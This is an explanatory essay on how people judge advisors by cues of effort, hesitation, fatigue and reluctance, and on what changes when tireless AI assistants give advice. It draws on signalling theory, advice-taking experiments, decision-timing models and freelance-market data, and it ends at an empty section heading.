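# Missing signs of effort and doubt: how people calibrate trust in tireless AI assistants

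## What signs of effort and doubt do people look for in an advisor?

People who take advice have to judge both the answer and the advisor. When the answer is hard to check, they rely mostly on their judgment of the advisor. They base much of that judgment on manner, such as how long the reply took, how sure the advisor sounded, and whether the advisor seemed tired or unwilling to commit. AI assistants built on large language models now give a lot of advice, and their manner hardly changes from one answer to the next.

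Suppose a nurse on a night shift asks a colleague whether two drugs can go through the same drip. He is in his eleventh hour of work. He pauses, sighs and says, "I think so, but I'd have to check." His answer amounts to a yes, but she also learns that he had to search for it, that he is unsure and tired, and that he would rather she didn't act on his word alone. At 3 a.m. she types the same question into an AI assistant and gets two tidy paragraphs, in the same tone it would have used at noon, from which she learns only that the answer is yes.

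People consult AI assistants at night. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten American health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside 8am to 5pm, though an even spread around the clock would put about 63% there, since those hours make up 15 of the day's 24. *It's About Time* (2025), which analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot, found that phone users turn at night to health, wellness and philosophy. A wrong answer to such questions can matter, and a human advisor is probably asleep at that hour.

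### Four friction cues

A cue is any observable feature that lets a listener infer something hidden, whether or not anyone meant to convey it. The colleague on the ward showed four relevant cues: effort, hesitation, fatigue and reluctance. These are the friction cues, the signs that an answer did not come easily.

Effort can be a sign of competence or of a lack of it. An advisor who spends an hour on a question has taken care over it, but the time spent also suggests that the advisor found the question hard, and a real expert might have answered at once.

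Hesitation is a sign of how confident an advisor is in a particular answer. Earlier work summarised by Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, shows that people say "uh" and "um" when they are unsure. *Dynamic facial movements shape how confident speakers appear* adds high or rising pitch, slow speech, the word "maybe" and a puzzled "thinking face" to the list. In *The Feeling of Anothers Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) played people recorded replies to general-knowledge questions. Listeners thought a speaker was less likely to know the answer after a longer delay before giving one, but more likely to know it after a longer delay before saying "I don't know".

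Signs of fatigue reflect an advisor's present condition. A colleague who is reliable at the start of a shift may be much less so by the end. A nurse who sees him yawn can give tonight's answer less weight without thinking worse of him in general.

Reluctance is evidence of whether an advisor is sincere, but it is the hardest of the four signs to interpret. An advisor who is visibly uncomfortable admitting something awkward is probably not making it up. But if the advisor is slow to answer at all, they may be hiding something or may just not want the responsibility.

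Listeners seem to judge a speaker's certainty and honesty from much the same sounds. In *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021), 20 French speakers listened to 880 pairs of nonsense words in which a computer had randomly altered the pitch, loudness and speed. In one session they chose the voice in each pair that sounded more certain, and in another, a week apart, the voice that sounded more dishonest. Nearly the same pattern of sound drove both choices. A voice that fell in pitch sounded both certain and honest. Goupil and colleagues favour the explanation that listeners are hearing mental effort, which strains the voice whether the speaker is searching a memory or inventing a lie. If that is right, the nurse can hear the effort in her colleague's voice, but she has to know something about him and the situation to tell doubt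 from evasion.

People also tend to extend the inference from the answer to the person giving it. According to *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*, people who hear confidence in a voice infer that the speaker is intelligent, expert and credible.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a belief about an advisor, and reliance is acting on its advice. The two come apart all the time. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with automatic systems, give the case of an operator who trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on. The reverse happens as well: at 3 a.m. the nurse might act on a guess she barely believes, because nobody else is awake. (Lee and See call trust an attitude that rests on beliefs, a finer distinction than most of the experiments can pick up.)

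Calibrated trust rises and falls with the advisor's actual accuracy. Too much trust leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system failed, until it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. More trust is therefore not a sensible goal in itself, and *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues that designers should stop treating it as one.

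Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. The term is useful for single answers too. Someone can correctly believe that an advisor is right 80% of the time and trust every answer to that same degree. This trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but it doesn't help the person decide which answers to check. For that, the person needs a sign that differs between good and bad answers, and hesitation might be one.

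### Measuring how far people follow advice

Trust is hard to observe, so psychologists mostly measure reliance, and their standard tool is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the "judge", makes a numerical estimate. The judge then sees an advisor's estimate and may revise. The measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

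A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it fully. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) illustrates the calculation with the year the Suez Canal opened. The judge first estimates 1905, and the advisor says 1830. If the judge then settles on 1885, the estimate has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 20/75, or about 0.27.

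That is the mean Yaniv found across 30 students and 15 questions about historical dates, with a cash bonus for accuracy. The canal opened in 1869. Averaging the two estimates would have given 1867 or 1868, while the judge who moves only to 1885 is 16 years out. Averaging will not usually come this close, but independent errors partly cancel when people combine estimates this way, and people who cling to their first estimate lose some of that benefit.

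Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. People therefore respond to what they hear about an advisor, but only modestly.

A mean weight of 0.3 could come from ten judges who each move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three who adopt it outright and seven who ignore it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, built a model of advice-taking around these different responses, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* raises the same problem for advice from a machine. A low weight also doesn't prove distrust. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that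 judges' confidence in their own first answer matters alongside their trust in the advice, so a judge may think well of an advisor and still keep that answer.

A more awkward limit here is that the judge in these experiments seldom meets the advisor. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* describes the typical advisor as absent and unknown, and Bailey and colleagues left the interaction between judge and advisor out of their analysis because most studies kept it anonymous. The judge usually can't see the advisor's face or hear their voice. Some experimenters restore a single cue. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) attached a confidence percentage to each piece of advice. But most of this literature describes people taking bare numbers from strangers, which is closer to using a chat window than to asking a colleague.

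### What one cue is worth

Some invented numbers show how much a hesitation could be worth. An advisor is right 80% of the time. The advisor hesitates on 20% of the right answers and on 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitates | 16 | 12 | 28 | 57% |
| Does not hesitate | 64 | 8 | 72 | 89% |
| All answers | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

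A listener who hears no hesitation can raise their estimate that the answer is right from 80% to 89%. A listener who hears hesitation should lower it to 57%, which is still better than even, so it makes sense to check the answer rather than discard it.

The benefit shows up when checking takes a lot of effort. A listener who looks up only the 28 hesitant answers catches 12 of the 20 errors, or 60%. If a second advisor is also right 80% of the time but sounds the same on every answer, the listener has to choose which 28 to check at random, and will catch 28% of the errors on average. Catching 60% this way would take 60 checks. The hesitant advisor is therefore much safer to work with, even though both are equally accurate.

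Checking 28 answers in 100 is a realistic amount of effort. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted 489,283 exchanges between assistants and users. When users replied to a claim that could be checked, they visibly questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Much of this was weak checking, such as asking the same assistant "Are you sure?" The records do not show which users looked something up elsewhere.

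All of this depends on the gap between 20% and 60%. If the advisor hesitates equally often on right and wrong answers, the cue is no better than checking answers at random, and if the advisor hesitates more often on right answers, it is worse. For example, if the advisor hesitated on 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a listener who checked those 26 answers would find 2 of the 20 errors, while 26 random checks would find about 5.

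A machine's stated confidence can also be misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six language models on inferring writers' ages. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. For three of those models, sending the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have meant checking the answers more likely to be right. The task was narrow and unusual, but the results show that we can't assume a model will be less confident when it is wrong.

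### How an assistant writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. The model does not work shifts, and for a text of a given length, each token takes about the same amount of computation whether the question is trivial or impossible, so the words do not come out more slowly when the answer is less reliable.

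A language model produces its tone by the same process as its content. It writes "I'm fairly sure" because the phrase is a likely continuation, and it doesn't have to check a record of past accuracy first. In a quiz for lay readers in *PatchLens* (2026), a model writes that it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. One of the wrong answers is that the 99% reflects the model's measured accuracy on geography questions. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they express it.

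Many current assistants generate a reasoning trace, text in which the model works on the question, before giving a final answer. Traces vary in length and the user may have to wait for them, so the wait might indicate how difficult the question was, but only measurements can show whether it does. Biswas and Lin warn that the trace, which is also generated text, does not reveal the model's internal computation.

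An assistant's manner can follow its accuracy, but it doesn't have to. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2025 and earlier to put a number on their confidence. The models averaged 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, and their accuracy was generally higher on questions where they were more confident. But they were far too confident on the hardest questions. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, when the true figure was under 10%. In ordinary use, people mostly go by tone rather than by numbers a researcher has asked for, and tone is easy to change. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers rewrote the same explanations in hedged, neutral and confident wording, which they assigned at random to both sound and faulty reasoning.

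When people can't see the useful cues, they judge by other ones. The older adults in *Wearing Trust* (2026) could not see how well their health wearables sensed anything, so they judged them by price, brand and how medical they looked. People could easily judge an AI assistant by its fluent prose in the same way.

Two questions remain. Do AI assistants lack these signs of effort and doubt, or do they show honest signs of difficulty that people overlook or misread? Where the signs are missing, should designers add a pause, a warning or an expression of doubt, given that a cue that doesn't vary with the assistant's accuracy can be worse than none?

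## Why would a costly behaviour be more believable than words?

The colleague on the night shift could have said "yes, that's fine" as easily as he said he would have to check. Saying either takes him the same effort whether or not he knows the answer, so the nurse learns little from his words unless she already trusts him. If he spends ten minutes looking it up, she learns more, because a colleague who didn't care about being right probably wouldn't have bothered.

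In the 1970s an economist and a biologist each proposed an explanation of why behaviour like this can be informative. Both explanations involve cost, but it took some time, at least in biology, to settle whose cost matters.

### A price that only some will pay

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can't tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Applicants can say what they like about themselves. They can also get an education, which takes time, money and effort, and Spence assumed that it costs more productive applicants less. In his example, education doesn't make anyone better at the job, but the employer can still use it to tell which applicants are more productive.

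The same reasoning works for advice. Suppose an advisor gains 10 from being believed, in fees, standing or anything else the advisor values. Some advisors are careful and others are careless. The listener can see an advisor's effort, but not whether the advisor is careful. Each unit of effort lowers a careful advisor's payoff by 1 and a careless one's by 2, perhaps because the careless one has to read up on things the careful one already knows. The listener decides to believe anyone who puts in at least E units.

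- A careful advisor who meets the bar ends up with 10 − E, which is worth having if E is below 10.
- A careless advisor who meets it ends up with 10 − 2E, which is worth having only if E is below 5.

Any bar between 5 and 10 therefore separates them. If it stands at 6, the careful advisor clears it and is 4 better off, while the careless one would lose 2 and doesn't try. The listener's rule turns out to be right every time, so the listener has no reason to drop it. Spence calls beliefs like this self-confirming. His employer hires on a belief, sees how the new people work out, and finds nothing to correct. (Many people who take advice never find out how it worked out, which is a serious gap in the analogy.)

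A listener who demands 9 units of effort learns exactly what a listener who demands 6 learns, but the careful advisor has to put in 3 more units. Spence found the same with education, where raising the required level improves the sorting "not one bit" and only uses up resources. Signalling can even leave every advisor worse off. If half of all advisors are careful and nobody can tell which, each might get half credit, worth 5, for no effort. A careful advisor who has to put in 6 units to earn full credit is left with 4. The listener does gain from knowing who is careful, but whether that gain justifies the effort depends on what the listener has to decide.

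If both advisors now have a tool that cuts the cost of effort to 0.1 per unit, six units cost each of them only 0.6. Both put in the effort, so the listener learns nothing from it. Requiring more effort doesn't help, because no amount would be worthwhile for one advisor but not the other. Both would still put in 60 units, at a cost of 6, and neither would put in more than 100.

Lower costs alone would not stop the bar from separating careful advisors from careless ones. The bar has to lie between 10 divided by the careless advisor's cost and 10 divided by the careful advisor's cost. If the tool had cut the costs to 0.1 for the careful advisor and 0.2 for the careless one, any bar between 50 and 100 would work as well as the old one did. When the two costs are equal, the range is empty and no bar works.

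Spence also noticed that people may keep making an effort after it has stopped conveying information. He described job requirements that are stable even though they convey nothing and serve no function. Similarly, if listeners take a lack of effort as proof of carelessness, every advisor will put in the customary amount to avoid that judgment, for example by padding a report to the expected length.

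### Whose cost keeps a signal honest?

In biology, the idea came from Amotz Zahavi, who asked in 1975 how an ornament like the peacock's train could evolve when it seems to make survival harder. He proposed that a peahen can rely on the train as a sign of good condition because it makes survival harder, and a peacock must be in good condition to survive with it. Zahavi called the train a handicap and later extended the idea into a general "handicap principle" under which reliable signals have to be costly, and even wasteful.

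Critics found it hard to see why natural selection would favour waste. Many biologists accepted the principle only after 1990, when Grafen, in *Biological signals as handicaps*, set out a formal model and concluded that it vindicated Zahavi's major claims. In Grafen's main example a male's fitness is

fitness = pʳ × qᵃ

where p is what the female gives in response to his display, r sets how much that adds to his reproductive success, a is how much he advertises, and q, a number between 0 and 1, is his quality. The term qᵃ is his chance of survival. Take a strong male with q = 0.7 and a weak one with q = 0.5. One more unit of advertising multiplies the strong male's chance of survival by 0.7 and the weak male's by 0.5. Suppose the extra display raises reproductive success by 60%. The strong male's fitness changes by a factor of 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12, a gain of 12%. For the weak male the factor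 is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, a loss of 20%. So the strong male displays more and the weak one holds back.

According to Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026), in *A general signalling theory*, Grafen misread his own equations. The strong male in this example displays because he gains more than he loses, and the weak male doesn't copy him because copying would cost more than it would bring. Honesty therefore depends on what a cheat would lose by cheating, not on the cost to honest males. Számadó and colleagues point to several models in which honest signals cost nothing. They also report a 2022 experiment with human players, in which honesty appeared whenever good and bad senders faced different trade-offs, whether the honest signal was costly, free or even profitable to send.

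The same is true of the advisors. Suppose the careful advisor enjoys looking things up, so effort costs them nothing, while it still costs the careless advisor 2 per unit. Any bar above 5 now separates the two at no cost to the careful one. Guarantees work similarly. A roofer who promises to pay for any leak loses nothing if the roof is sound.

Számadó and colleagues want to replace the phrase "costly signalling" with talk of trade-offs. This part of the dispute seems to be largely about words. Some of the theorists they criticise for keeping the old name also say that the potential cost of faking is what matters, and Spence's condition was always about a difference in costs. Zahavi's stronger claim, that waste is what makes a signal reliable, looks very doubtful. Számadó and colleagues find no unambiguous evidence for it from decades of research, even in showcase examples such as the peacock's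 train.

According to signalling theory, an advisor's effort is a reason to trust them only to the extent that the same effort would have been harder for someone who didn't know or didn't care. People often give credit for effort itself, though, a habit psychologists call the effort heuristic.

### Words that cost nothing

Most advice is what economists call cheap talk, a message that costs the same to send whether it is true or false. It can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's report, with an outcome that matters to both. They showed that unless the two want the same thing, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

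Suppose a builder knows how many days a repair needs, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The customer wants to pay for exactly that many days, but the builder would like to be paid for 10 more. If the customer believed exact figures, the builder would add 10 to each one, and the customer would soon stop believing them. A vaguer report can still be believable. For example, the builder could call anything under 30 days "a small job" and anything over 30 "a big job", and the customer would pay for the middle of the range, 15 days or 65.

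A builder with a 20-day job would like to be paid for 30 days, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so truthfully saying "small" serves the builder best. With a 40-day job, the builder would like to be paid for 50, which is closer to 65. With a job of exactly 30 days, the builder has no preference. Neither party has a reason to act differently, and the customer has learned something from words that cost nothing.

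This builder can sustain at most two categories. A builder who wanted only 2 extra days could sustain up to five, and if the builder wanted 25 or more, nothing the builder said would be informative. In this sense, Sobel and Crawford found talk more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

Concern for reputation can also keep people honest. Spence wrote about job applicants because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliability, and in his model a costly signal takes its place. Someone who gives advice repeatedly has more to lose. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which a leader knew more than the followers about a joint investment and often stood to gain more from it than they did. The leader could recommend investing at no cost. To stay believable, leaders sometimes held back recommendations that could have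 profited them.

Reputation can make an expert's advice credible without making their stated confidence credible. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) models an expert who wants above all to look well informed, and whom people judge by comparing the advice with what happens. In the most informative equilibrium, the expert sends at most two different messages, however many are available. Listeners can therefore trust the direction of the advice but not its strength. "Buy" may be credible, but "buy, and I'm very sure" tells them nothing more. If real experts behave anything like this, a listener who wants to know how sure an advisor is will need evidence other than the advisor's words, and hesitation is one of the few signs available.

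### Which friction cues are hard to fake?

Most cues are not messages at all. A signal is behaviour that someone produces in order to influence what the listener believes. An index is a cue with a physical tie to the state it reveals, so that it is hard to produce without being in that state. (Spence used "index" more loosely, for any observable trait that a person can't alter at will, such as age.)

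A common example of an index is the roar of a red deer stag, because the spacing of its resonances depends on the length of the vocal tract, and so on the animal's size. Számadó and colleagues are sceptical even of this example. They say that biologists have not tested most of these supposed physical limits, and that it is very hard to tell whether an animal cannot fake a signal or merely has nothing to gain by faking it. It is safer to treat "hard to fake" as a matter of degree.

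Fatigue is probably the closest of the four friction cues to an index. Tiredness itself causes the yawn and the slack face, and they are hard to suppress late in a long shift. People also have more reason to hide tiredness than to fake it. A nurse can therefore mostly trust a colleague's signs of exhaustion, but a brisk manner at 4 a.m. is less reliable because it may only be the effect of coffee.

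An unplanned pause is similar. Searching memory takes time, and speakers can't give an answer before they find it, though they can guess. But anyone can also pause on purpose, and an advisor who has learned that clients see a pause as a sign of care has a reason to do so. A deliberate pause of the same length would be a signal that takes little effort to produce. How closely the length of an unplanned pause tracks difficulty would have to be measured.

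Effort is different because advisors usually choose how much of it to show. The listener rarely sees the work itself, only a thick report or a mention of a late night. Under Spence's condition, such a display is informative only if a worse advisor would have found it harder to produce.

Reluctance can be the easiest sign of all to give, since saying "I hate to say this, but" takes no effort and commits the speaker to nothing. It becomes more believable when the speaker gives something up. A salesman who admits with visible discomfort that the cheaper model would do loses commission, and one who cared only about commission would have kept quiet. His discomfort adds little, though, because the listener could have believed the admission without it, given that it went against his interest.

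### What happened when written effort became cheap

Before large language models, it was hard to write a well-tailored letter without reading what it was replying to. That changed quickly enough for researchers to compare the periods before and after. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. In April 2023, the site gave paying members a button that writes the proposal for them. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

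The researchers measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a job post and the application. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, this averaged under a minute and a half. To measure tailoring, they had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18 on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had evidently read the post and understood the task. A near-copy of the same worker's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. On a test sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

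Before ChatGPT, workers who took longer wrote better-tailored proposals. Even among proposals by the same worker, doubling the time went with a tailoring score about 0.4 points higher, against an average of 5.2. The link was weak, but employers favoured better-tailored proposals. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. This preference seems to have been justified, because hired workers with better-tailored proposals more often finished the job with a five-star rating. The time spent on proposals accounted for much of that link.

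Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9 points, and among them the relation was reversed, with a doubling of time going with a score about 0.24 points lower for the same worker. One plausible reason is that the tool's first draft scores well, so a worker who edits it mostly removes tailoring. Galdin and Silbert also found that across all proposals from the later period, with or without the tool, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star job. Time spent still predicted one as strongly as before, but employers could no longer tell how much effort a worker had made.

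The value employers put on a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring fell from about $26 to $15. The decline began soon after ChatGPT came out, before the site had introduced its own tool.

To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a version of Spence's model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without written signals. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, the least able fifth were hired 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they hired less able workers but paid them less.

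These effects are simulated. The model assumes that effort is less of a burden for abler workers, which is Spence's condition, so it can't test that condition. It also removes the written signal completely, while real employers still paid some attention to it in 2024. The before-and-after records are firmer evidence. More than three quarters of the early applications with a usable time took less than two minutes, yet even this small effort made the proposals informative, and a tool that saved workers those two minutes undermined that.

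Three well-organised paragraphs addressed to a person's exact question used to mean that somebody had thought about it for a while. People who ask an AI assistant for advice now get such paragraphs for any question.

### Do readers adjust?

People reading a single email seem to adjust much less than employers on Freelancer.com, who read many proposals and saw how the jobs turned out. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email from "Alex", which was a thank-you note from a friend, feedback from a colleague or one of two job applications. The researchers had generated all the emails with ChatGPT. They told some participants that Alex had written every word, some that a chatbot had written the whole message, some that it could be either, and the rest nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

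| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex (standardised) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | +0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | +0.39 |
| Could be either | +0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

People who knew that a chatbot had written the email judged Alex harshly, and some called Alex lazy. People who heard nothing about AI rated Alex just as highly as those who knew the email was Alex's own work. People who knew that either Alex or a chatbot could have written it rated Alex slightly lower, by about as much as if they thought there was a 19% chance that a chatbot wrote it.

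Zhu and Molnar call these impressions overly positive, because 46% of the same participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That seems fair for the group who heard nothing, since they made no allowance for chatbot use. It is less clear that 19% is too low, because the 46% counts everyone who used a chatbot at least once. On average, participants had used one on 2.25 of the 14 days, or about 16% of days, and that includes light editing. Readers who remember to be suspicious may be suspicious to about the right degree, but people seldom remember unless someone brings it up.

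A reader who sees a label disclosing AI help might take it as evidence against the sender, or might simply learn less from the message. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, separated these possibilities by including unkind messages as well as kind ones, in two studies with 399 participants. In one study, a friend called John either apologised for a neighbourhood event that had gone badly or blamed the participant for it. Some messages carried a label saying that AI had helped with parts of them. Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write that way.

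The label made the apology weaker evidence of warmth and the blame weaker evidence of coldness. In the other study, labelling thanks and apologies lowered people's ratings of the sender's warmth, but labelling boasts and blame did not. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that a label weakens whatever the message would otherwise show about the sender.

Spence's model would predict this result, since a signal that has become easy to send should lose its meaning but not take on the opposite one. The reactions to Alex seem harsher than that. The wording may explain the difference, because "parts of this message" allows that the sender cared, while Alex had delegated the whole task and changed nothing. Both experiments used imaginary senders, and people may judge a real friend more or less harshly.

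### When someone sells the signal

Spence treats the costs of signalling as given, but AI companies now set some of them. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds a seller of writing assistance to a model with abler and less able senders. The seller chooses the tool's quality and price, and the reader can't see who used it. Vaccari assumes that the tool saves everyone effort, but saves less able senders more. In support, he cites a study by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, which found that AI improved the cover letters of weaker applicants the most.

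In this model, AI assistance can do harm even if readers can still tell the two groups apart perfectly. Suppose a tool cuts the cost per unit of effort from 1 to 0.8 for the careful advisor in the earlier example, and from 2 to 1 for the careless one. To keep careless advisors out, the listener now has to require more than 10 units of effort, up from more than 5. The careful advisor's total cost rises from a little over 5 to a little over 8, plus whatever the tool costs, while the listener knows exactly as much as before.

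A seller can profit from this by improving the tool for weaker writers, which forces stronger writers to produce more to stand out, and so to buy more assistance. When several companies offer the same finished technology, competition lowers prices to the cost of running it, and signals fully reveal ability. But if the technology is expensive to develop, a single company may end up with the market, and its most profitable prices can lead weaker and stronger writers to submit identical work.

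This model is theoretical, assumes only two types of people, and uses no data. Its most practical element is what Vaccari calls a hard signal, such as a supervised work trial, which AI can't easily do for the applicant. Readers can ask for more of this evidence when written work no longer helps them tell people apart. But in the model, the seller may respond by changing which group it serves, which can leave readers knowing less. Employers do seem to be looking for evidence that is harder to generate. Vaccari cites another study of Freelancer.com, by Cui and colleagues, which found that employers turned to workers' job histories as written applications became less informative.

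## What does a pause reveal about an advisor's answer?

When the nurse's colleague takes four seconds to say "I think so", the nurse would like to know whether the delay means a mistake is more likely. In psychologists' standard model of the timing of simple choices, a slow answer can be either more or less likely to be right. People slow down on harder questions, which they get wrong more often, but they also slow down when they are being more careful, which makes them more accurate.

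### Why hard questions and careful people are both slow

The drift-diffusion model describes how a person chooses between two options, such as yes and no. The person starts undecided, with a running total of zero, and continuously adds small amounts of evidence from memory or the senses. Evidence for the right answer raises the total, and evidence for the wrong one lowers it. On average the total rises at a rate μ, the drift rate, which is high for easy questions and close to zero for very hard ones. The evidence is noisy, so the total also fluctuates randomly, and σ measures the size of these fluctuations. The person answers as soon as the total reaches a boundary, correctly at +δ and incorrectly at −δ.

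The boundary δ is the amount of evidence the person wants before answering. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people’s inferences about others’ preferences*, treat it as a measure of carefulness. Two formulas follow from the model:

average time = (δ/μ) × tanh(μδ/σ²)

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μδ/σ²))

The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1. With σ set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, three cases show how difficulty and care affect the answer:

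| | Drift rate μ | Boundary δ | Average time | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Hard question | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Hard question, more care | 0.5 | 2 | 3.05 | 88% |

The hard question takes about twice as long as the easy one, and the error rate rises from 2% to 27%. If the advisor then demands twice as much evidence, the hard question takes more than three times as long as before, but the error rate falls to 12%.

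A listener usually doesn't know how hard the question was for the advisor or how careful the advisor was being, and a pause is useful only as a clue to one or the other. If the listener knew both, the pause would add nothing, because in this model slow and fast answers are equally likely to be right when difficulty and care are the same. The meaning of a pause therefore depends on whether difficulty or care varies more.

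Suppose one advisor is always equally careful (δ = 1), but half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Another advisor gets only hard questions and takes extra care (δ = 2) over a random half of them. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer is right after a short or a long wait:

| Time before the answer | Difficulty varies, care is constant | Care varies, difficulty is constant |
|---|---|---|
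| 0.25 | 90% | 73% |
| 2 | 75% | 83% |

A listener who has learned to distrust slow answers from one of these advisors would be wrong to distrust them from the other. (The model describes human choices, and delays in a machine's reply can have quite different causes.)

In practice, people seem to assume that a longer pause means a harder choice. Gates and colleagues give the example of a friend who immediately picks a film over a hike, then picks the film over a museum after a long pause. She probably likes museums more than hiking. In their experiments, people drew this kind of conclusion and used it to predict choices between options they had never seen the person compare. The same reasoning works for advice. If a doctor rules out one drug immediately and another only after some thought, the one that took thought is probably the doctor's second choice.

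### Slow agreement

A pause can also show that someone had doubts about an answer they went along with. Frydman and Krajbich (2022) tested this in *Using Response Times to Infer Others’ Private Information* with 72 Ohio State University students, who played in groups of eight. The players took turns predicting which of two equally likely states, A or B, was true, and earned $1 if they were right. Each player had a private clue that was right two times in three, and could see all the earlier predictions but not the clues behind them.

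In this game, sensible people can follow each other into a mistake. The first player has only a clue and follows it. Suppose the first two players both choose A, and the third has a clue for B. That makes two clues for A and one for B, so the odds favour A by 2 to 1 and the third player should choose A too. The third player would have chosen A with either clue, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice and should reason the same way. Economists call this an information cascade. In one round out of nine, the first two clues are both wrong, and the whole group may then choose wrongly.

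In a cascade, later players all make the same choice, so their choices don't reveal their clues. Their response times may still differ, because the decision is harder for someone whose clue disagrees with the majority.

Each student played 15 rounds seeing only the earlier players' choices, and 15 also seeing how long each earlier player had taken to decide. Every turn lasted ten seconds no matter how quickly the player decided, so players couldn't time each other in the rounds that didn't show decision times.

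The response times did reveal the players' clues. In the rounds without the list, players who followed the majority took 1.9 seconds on average when their own clue agreed with it and 3.9 seconds when it didn't. Choices that followed the majority were much less informative, since only 66% of them matched the player's clue. The timing difference remained when all the earlier players had made the same choice, so it didn't simply reflect how divided the group was.

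The students also used the decision times. Frydman and Krajbich looked at players who chose fourth or later and whose clue conflicted with the choice just before theirs. These players stuck with their own clue 65.5% of the time when that choice had taken more than about two seconds, but only 33.1% of the time when it had been quicker. When the screen didn't show the times, the figures were 42.7% and 38.0%, which is not a reliable difference.

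This did not noticeably raise the players' winnings. In the same situations they won 58 cents per turn with the times and 56 cents without, a gap that could easily be chance. Frydman and Krajbich also simulated ideal players who could work out every earlier clue from the response times, and even their winnings rose only from 64 cents to 68. Most of that gain came from rounds in which the first two clues were wrong, so the researchers looked at those rounds separately. There the real players won 30 cents with the times and 11 cents without. The difference is statistically significant, but this is the more favourable of two comparisons, and the researchers turned to it because they expected the overall effect to be small. Each correct prediction paid $1, so 30 cents means that the players were right 30% of the time, still worse than tossing a coin.

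Some economists, including Eliaz and Rubinstein, have modelled slow decisions as better considered and therefore more informative. In this experiment, slow choices were correct less often, and students who were slow overall were no more accurate than quick ones. Once Frydman and Krajbich allowed for how strongly a player's clue conflicted with the earlier choices, speed no longer reliably predicted accuracy. The drift-diffusion model would predict this if the students were all about equally careful, because slowness would then reflect only difficulty.

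Suppose the nurse asks a second colleague about the two drugs after he has heard the first colleague say yes. If he agrees at once, he probably already held that view. But if he pauses for a long time before agreeing, he may have thought otherwise and given way, so she shouldn't count his answer as a second independent yes.

Nobody in the experiment had a reason to disguise a pause, because players' pay depended only on their own predictions. People do try to hide their pauses when they have a reason to. Frydman and Krajbich describe bargaining experiments in which sellers set their second price based on how long buyers took to reject the first offer. Buyers who knew this tried to reject the first offer faster. Quickness is harder to fake than a pause, because someone who answers before considering enough evidence will make more mistakes.

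### Fillers, pitch and faces

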